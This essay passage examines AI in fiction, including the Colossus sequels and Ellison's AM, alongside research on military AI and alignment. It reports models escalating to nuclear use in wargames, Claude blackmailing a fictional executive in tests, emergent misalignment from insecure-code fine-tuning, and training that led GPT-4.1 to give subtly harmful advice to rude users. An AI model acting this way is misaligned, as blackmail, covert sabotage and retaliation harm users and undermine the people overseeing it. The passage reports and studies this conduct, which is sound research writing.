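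The sequels make it harder to say that people should get rid of Colossus. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), set five years later, the new computer on the Isle of Wight has ended war and poverty. It also has a secret police, executes its opponents and runs cruel experiments on prisoners to learn about human emotion. Forbin and a resistance group disable it by feeding it a mathematical problem received by radio from Mars. As it breaks down, it tries to warn Forbin about a threat from space. One of the rebels, Edward Blake, immediately tries to seize power with a fleet of automated warships, and the Martians turn out to be on their way.

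In *Colossus and the Crab* (1977), the Martians want half of Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity. Blake revives the original Colossus in its mountain. Colossus first supports the Martian plan, but after Forbin dies destroying the machine that collects the oxygen, it negotiates a slower and safer extraction. Jones makes Colossus look necessary by inventing an enemy that only Colossus can deal with. Blake's attempt to seize power is a more realistic problem, because people who switch off a machine that runs the world need a plan for who will run it next.

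### Who would decide on a launch today?

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before.

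By July 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which lists none from Israel or North Korea. At an international conference in May 2026, the Trump administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, and Russia said that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

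A person is "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack a target until that person selects and authorises it. A person "on the loop" can stop an automatic attack but does not have to approve it. Colossus leaves people out of the loop altogether, so they can neither authorise its attacks nor stop them.

The American promise covers both informing the President's decision and carrying it out, while the joint statement with China covers only the decision itself. A president could make that decision personally and still rely on an AI system's mistaken report of an attack. The officers who dismissed the false alarm in 1960 had a reason to doubt it, which a president might not have. The Arms Control Association found no agreed rules for how nuclear forces may use AI, and no active talks on enforcing the principle.

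The two governments later agreed, in September 2026, to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involved" is weaker than "control", and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

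Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow AI that can launch nuclear weapons on its own, but have not formally committed to forgo it. Other nuclear agreements are also weakening. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

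### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Governments may still ask AI systems for advice. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how three language models would behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns, mostly against one another. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

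Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for limited strikes, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents made its already extreme choices worse. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something, even when they were losing.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

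Nuclear threats also worked much worse for the models than for Colossus, which gets human leaders to give in after the first missiles. After a model took an action at the nuclear level, which included threats, its opponent backed down only 25 percent of the time.

These results don't show that the models would start a nuclear war if they had the chance. The models were playing a game somebody had to win, with no real deaths and scenarios that often made backing down look disastrous. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used a simpler test and found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear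 weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent.

Some of the gap comes from how the two studies count. Payne counts a game if a model used nuclear weapons at any point, and the games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2 percent chance of using them each turn would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28). That is still far below Payne's figures, even for GPT-5.2, which both studies tested. The rest probably comes from the long contest against an opponent that also escalates, which a single multiple-choice question leaves out.

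Jensen and colleagues also found that the same model often gave different answers to the same prompt. All five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so a leader who asked only once could get either.

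## Why does AM hate its makers, and could a machine come to hate?

Like Colossus, AM begins as a military computer and links up with its counterparts in rival countries, but it then kills nearly all of humanity instead of ruling it as Colossus does. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream* (Ellison, 1967) is set inside AM, where the last five people alive have been prisoners for 109 years.

### What happens in the story

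One of the prisoners, Gorrister, often tells the history of AM to calm another, Benny, whom the computer has driven mad. When the Cold War became a third world war, the Chinese, the Russians and the Americans each built an AM and kept adding to it until the machines honeycombed the planet. One day AM "woke up and knew who he was", linked itself together and killed everyone except the five prisoners. Gorrister doesn't say which machine woke first. Summaries often say that the American one did and that it absorbed the other two, but that detail comes from the 1995 computer game.

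The initials AM stood first for Allied Mastercomputer and then for Adaptive Manipulator. Once the machine was sentient, people called it an Aggressive Menace, but by then it was too late. Finally it called itself AM, as in "I think, therefore I am".

AM keeps its five prisoners from ageing and tortures them. One of them, Nimdok, has a vision of canned food in ice caverns a hundred miles away, and they set out to find it. On the way AM blinds Benny for trying to escape, blows the group far off course with a hurricane from the wings of a giant bird, and starves them for months. They find the cans, but AM has provided nothing to open them with.

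Benny, crazed with hunger, begins to eat Gorrister's face. Ted, the narrator, sees that death is their only way out. He kills Benny and Gorrister with spears of ice, Ellen kills Nimdok, and Ted kills Ellen. AM cannot revive them. It turns Ted into a soft, slow creature with no mouth and no way to kill himself. He thinks hundreds of years have passed since then.

### Why AM hates people

AM describes its hatred to Ted at length but gives no reason for it. Ted supplies one: "We had allowed him to think, but to do nothing with it." AM could not wander, wonder or belong. It killed almost everyone in a rage, found that it was still trapped, and kept five people alive to punish them.

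Ted is a poor witness. He insists that AM has not tampered with his mind, but he says this during a tirade about how the other four hate him. Soon afterwards AM enters his mind and looks with interest at the "pockmarks" it has made there. Ted explains AM's hatred right after this visit, which he believes was meant to make him understand it. AM may have told him the truth or planted a story it wanted him to believe.

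Ellison supported the main part of Ted's account in a 2013 interview with Night Dive Studios, which had reissued the game. He said AM has great powers, but "it can't go anywhere, it can't do anything, it's trapped", and he compared it to an unloved child. His remark doesn't depend on Ted's damaged mind, though it came 46 years after the story and doesn't settle what the story means. Ted also claims that all machines have an "innate loathing" for the people who build them. Nothing else in the story supports this claim, and it closely resembles his suspicions about his companions.

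AM could have killed everyone without hatred, by continuing to fight the world war it was built for after the three sides' computers merged. Hatred better explains why it keeps five people alive, since they have no military use. By Ted's account, the makers gave AM a mind by accident, so they had no chance to plan for what it might want. Ellison called the story a warning about "the misuse of technology", which fits a disaster that started with a weapon.

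Critics have paid more attention to religion. In a 1976 essay, Charles Brady reads AM as a symbol of God and the journey as a "macabre Exodus". The story supports this reading, since AM sends manna and locusts and speaks as a burning bush. Ted decides that if there is a God, the God is AM, but he takes this back when AM fails to raise the dead. Darren Harris-Fain's 1991 essay, "Created in the Image of God", compares Ted, the narrator, with AM. They are most alike at the end, when Ted has a working mind but a body that can do almost nothing.

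### What people can do to AM

Nobody in the story tries to switch AM off, and it is hard to see how they could, since the machine fills the planet and its builders are long dead. AM lets the prisoners insult it freely, but it punishes attempts to escape and has stopped them from killing themselves.

The prisoners' only power over AM comes from its need for victims. AM can keep a body alive almost indefinitely but cannot revive the dead, so it loses a victim permanently with each death. Threatening to kill one another unless AM treated them better would probably have failed, because Ted's plan depends on surprise. He reckons he has only a heartbeat before AM steps in, and a threat would have given it much longer to act. After the killings, AM gives Ted a body that cannot hurt itself, so the same method cannot work again.

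The game gives people more power than the story does. Ellison co-wrote it and voiced AM. According to SF Encyclopedia's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*, the game centers on why AM saved these five people in particular, which the prisoners in the story never learn. The game gives each of them a guilty or painful past. Nimdok becomes a former Nazi doctor whose research AM uses to keep the prisoners alive. The Russian and Chinese computers survive as separate minds and help the player against AM. In the best ending, the player shuts down all three computers and 750 people wake from hibernation on the moon. Ellison had promised a game "you cannot possibly win", but his co-writer David Sears says he persuaded Ellison that a game with only bad endings was a mistake.

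In the story, extinction would have been better than what happens to people. Ted consoles himself that the four he helped to kill are "safe at last". Researchers use the term "s-risk", short for suffering risk, for the danger of a future with suffering on an astronomical scale. AM has very few victims, so its world would qualify only because their suffering lasts so long. The scenario also depends on an unusual motive, hatred, because a machine that only wanted people's land or energy would have no reason to keep them alive and in pain.

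### Is hatred only a human trait?

One objection to AM is that Ellison gave a machine a human emotion. People have bodies and a long history as social animals, which help explain why they hate those who have humiliated or injured them. A computer for directing troops has neither. Colossus is more plausible in this respect, because it can do terrible things just by pursuing its goal.

The objection doesn't show that a machine could never hate. Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, a blog post about AM, notes that many neuroscientists think the qualities behind consciousness need not be unique to biological tissue. But even if a machine could have feelings, they might be very different from ours.

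A machine may behave hatefully without feeling anything. A blackmail letter can ruin someone's life even if the sender copied it from a crime novel. AM was built for war, but developers train language models on human writing, which contains a great deal of spite and revenge. Much of that writing is fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites Alex Reisner's analysis for The Atlantic, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction.

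There is good evidence that models can become hostile without anyone intending it. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained well-behaved models on answers containing insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Researchers call this "emergent misalignment" because narrow training produces much broader misbehaviour.

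The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the code was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. This suggests that insecure code was not enough by itself. A helpful assistant has a good reason to write such code for teaching, but without that reason it seems careless or malicious. The models may have learned to act like a character who would harm a user, and kept doing so when the subject changed. That would explain the hostile answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models learned such characters from novels, internet arguments or something else, and it cannot show whether they felt anything.

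### Can stories make a model behave better?

Anthropic has tried to use fiction to improve its models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude models had blackmailed a fictional executive in the company's earlier experiments. They concluded that safety training had mostly covered ordinary chats, not situations where the model acts by itself. Without that guidance, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses an enormous collection of text. On this account, Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. This explanation fits the result of one test about sabotaging research, in which the model behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

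The researchers then had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. None of the stories were about blackmail, and many were about difficult conversations with users. They described the AI's reasons and state of mind as well as its actions. Training on a large set of these stories, together with other documents about the constitution, reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, compared with training on the documents alone.

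Explaining good behaviour also helped outside fiction. When the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI turning down temptations much like those in the tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the examples included more ethical reasoning. Examples of Claude advising people on their ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best test-like set, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader check of its behaviour.

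These experiments show that good stories can help. They are weaker evidence that bad stories caused the problem, because good stories might improve a model with a gap in its training no matter what had filled that gap before. Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) is more definite. The article quotes Anthropic's own phrase, "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which could include news and forum posts as well as novels.

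The researchers are also unsure which features of the stories matter. Kindness might be enough without the psychological detail. They mostly used small and medium-sized Claude models and warn that good results on a limited set of tests do not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

### Does fiction about hostile AI make models hostile?

A more direct test is to change what a model reads about AI from the beginning. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four versions of a small language model. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including evil fictional computers such as HAL. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

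The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of difficult situations, each with one good and one bad option. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not like those in the second.

| What the model read | Bad choices, situations like those in the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
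| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

So what models read about AI affects how they expect an AI to act. Good examples made much more difference than bad ones, and the extra bad examples had no effect on the second set of questions. After all four models had the same further training in helpfulness and safety, the model given extra bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one given ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, removing every story like Ellison's from the training data could be a mistake.

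The study doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. The filter removed research and news about AI along with the novels, and the artificial documents included lectures and research papers as well as science fiction. Positive fiction alone gave disappointing results. A set of classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, did much less than the documents written to match the test questions. Anthropic did have success with stories, but it used larger models and different tests, and its stories explained the AI's reasoning in detail. Tice and colleagues' method also did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their models were far less capable than the best ones, and they only had to choose between two answers, which is much easier than acting over a long task.

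*Story Imprinting* (2026) comes closer to AM's motive, because its characters retaliate against people who have mistreated them. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, the person asking becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model also gave subtly harmful advice while staying friendly in 16 percent of conversations with rude users, but never with polite ones. Without the 100 stories, the rate with rude users was under 1 percent.

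A model can even pick up an attitude that no character states. In another experiment, a different model read stories in which helpers gave good advice about spreadsheets while their body language showed that they disliked the work. When it later had to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone, it chose the spreadsheet 16 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories. This is far from hating humanity, but hints in the narration had changed the model's choices.

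All the characters in these stories were human, and the researchers trained the models on thousands of very similar stories shortly before testing them. One famous story among billions of pages would probably have a much weaker effect. The models also learned more from characters who resembled them. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, the model showed the helpful character's habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 percent. If the same is true of fictional computers, a polite assistant is more likely to learn bad habits from HAL than from AM.
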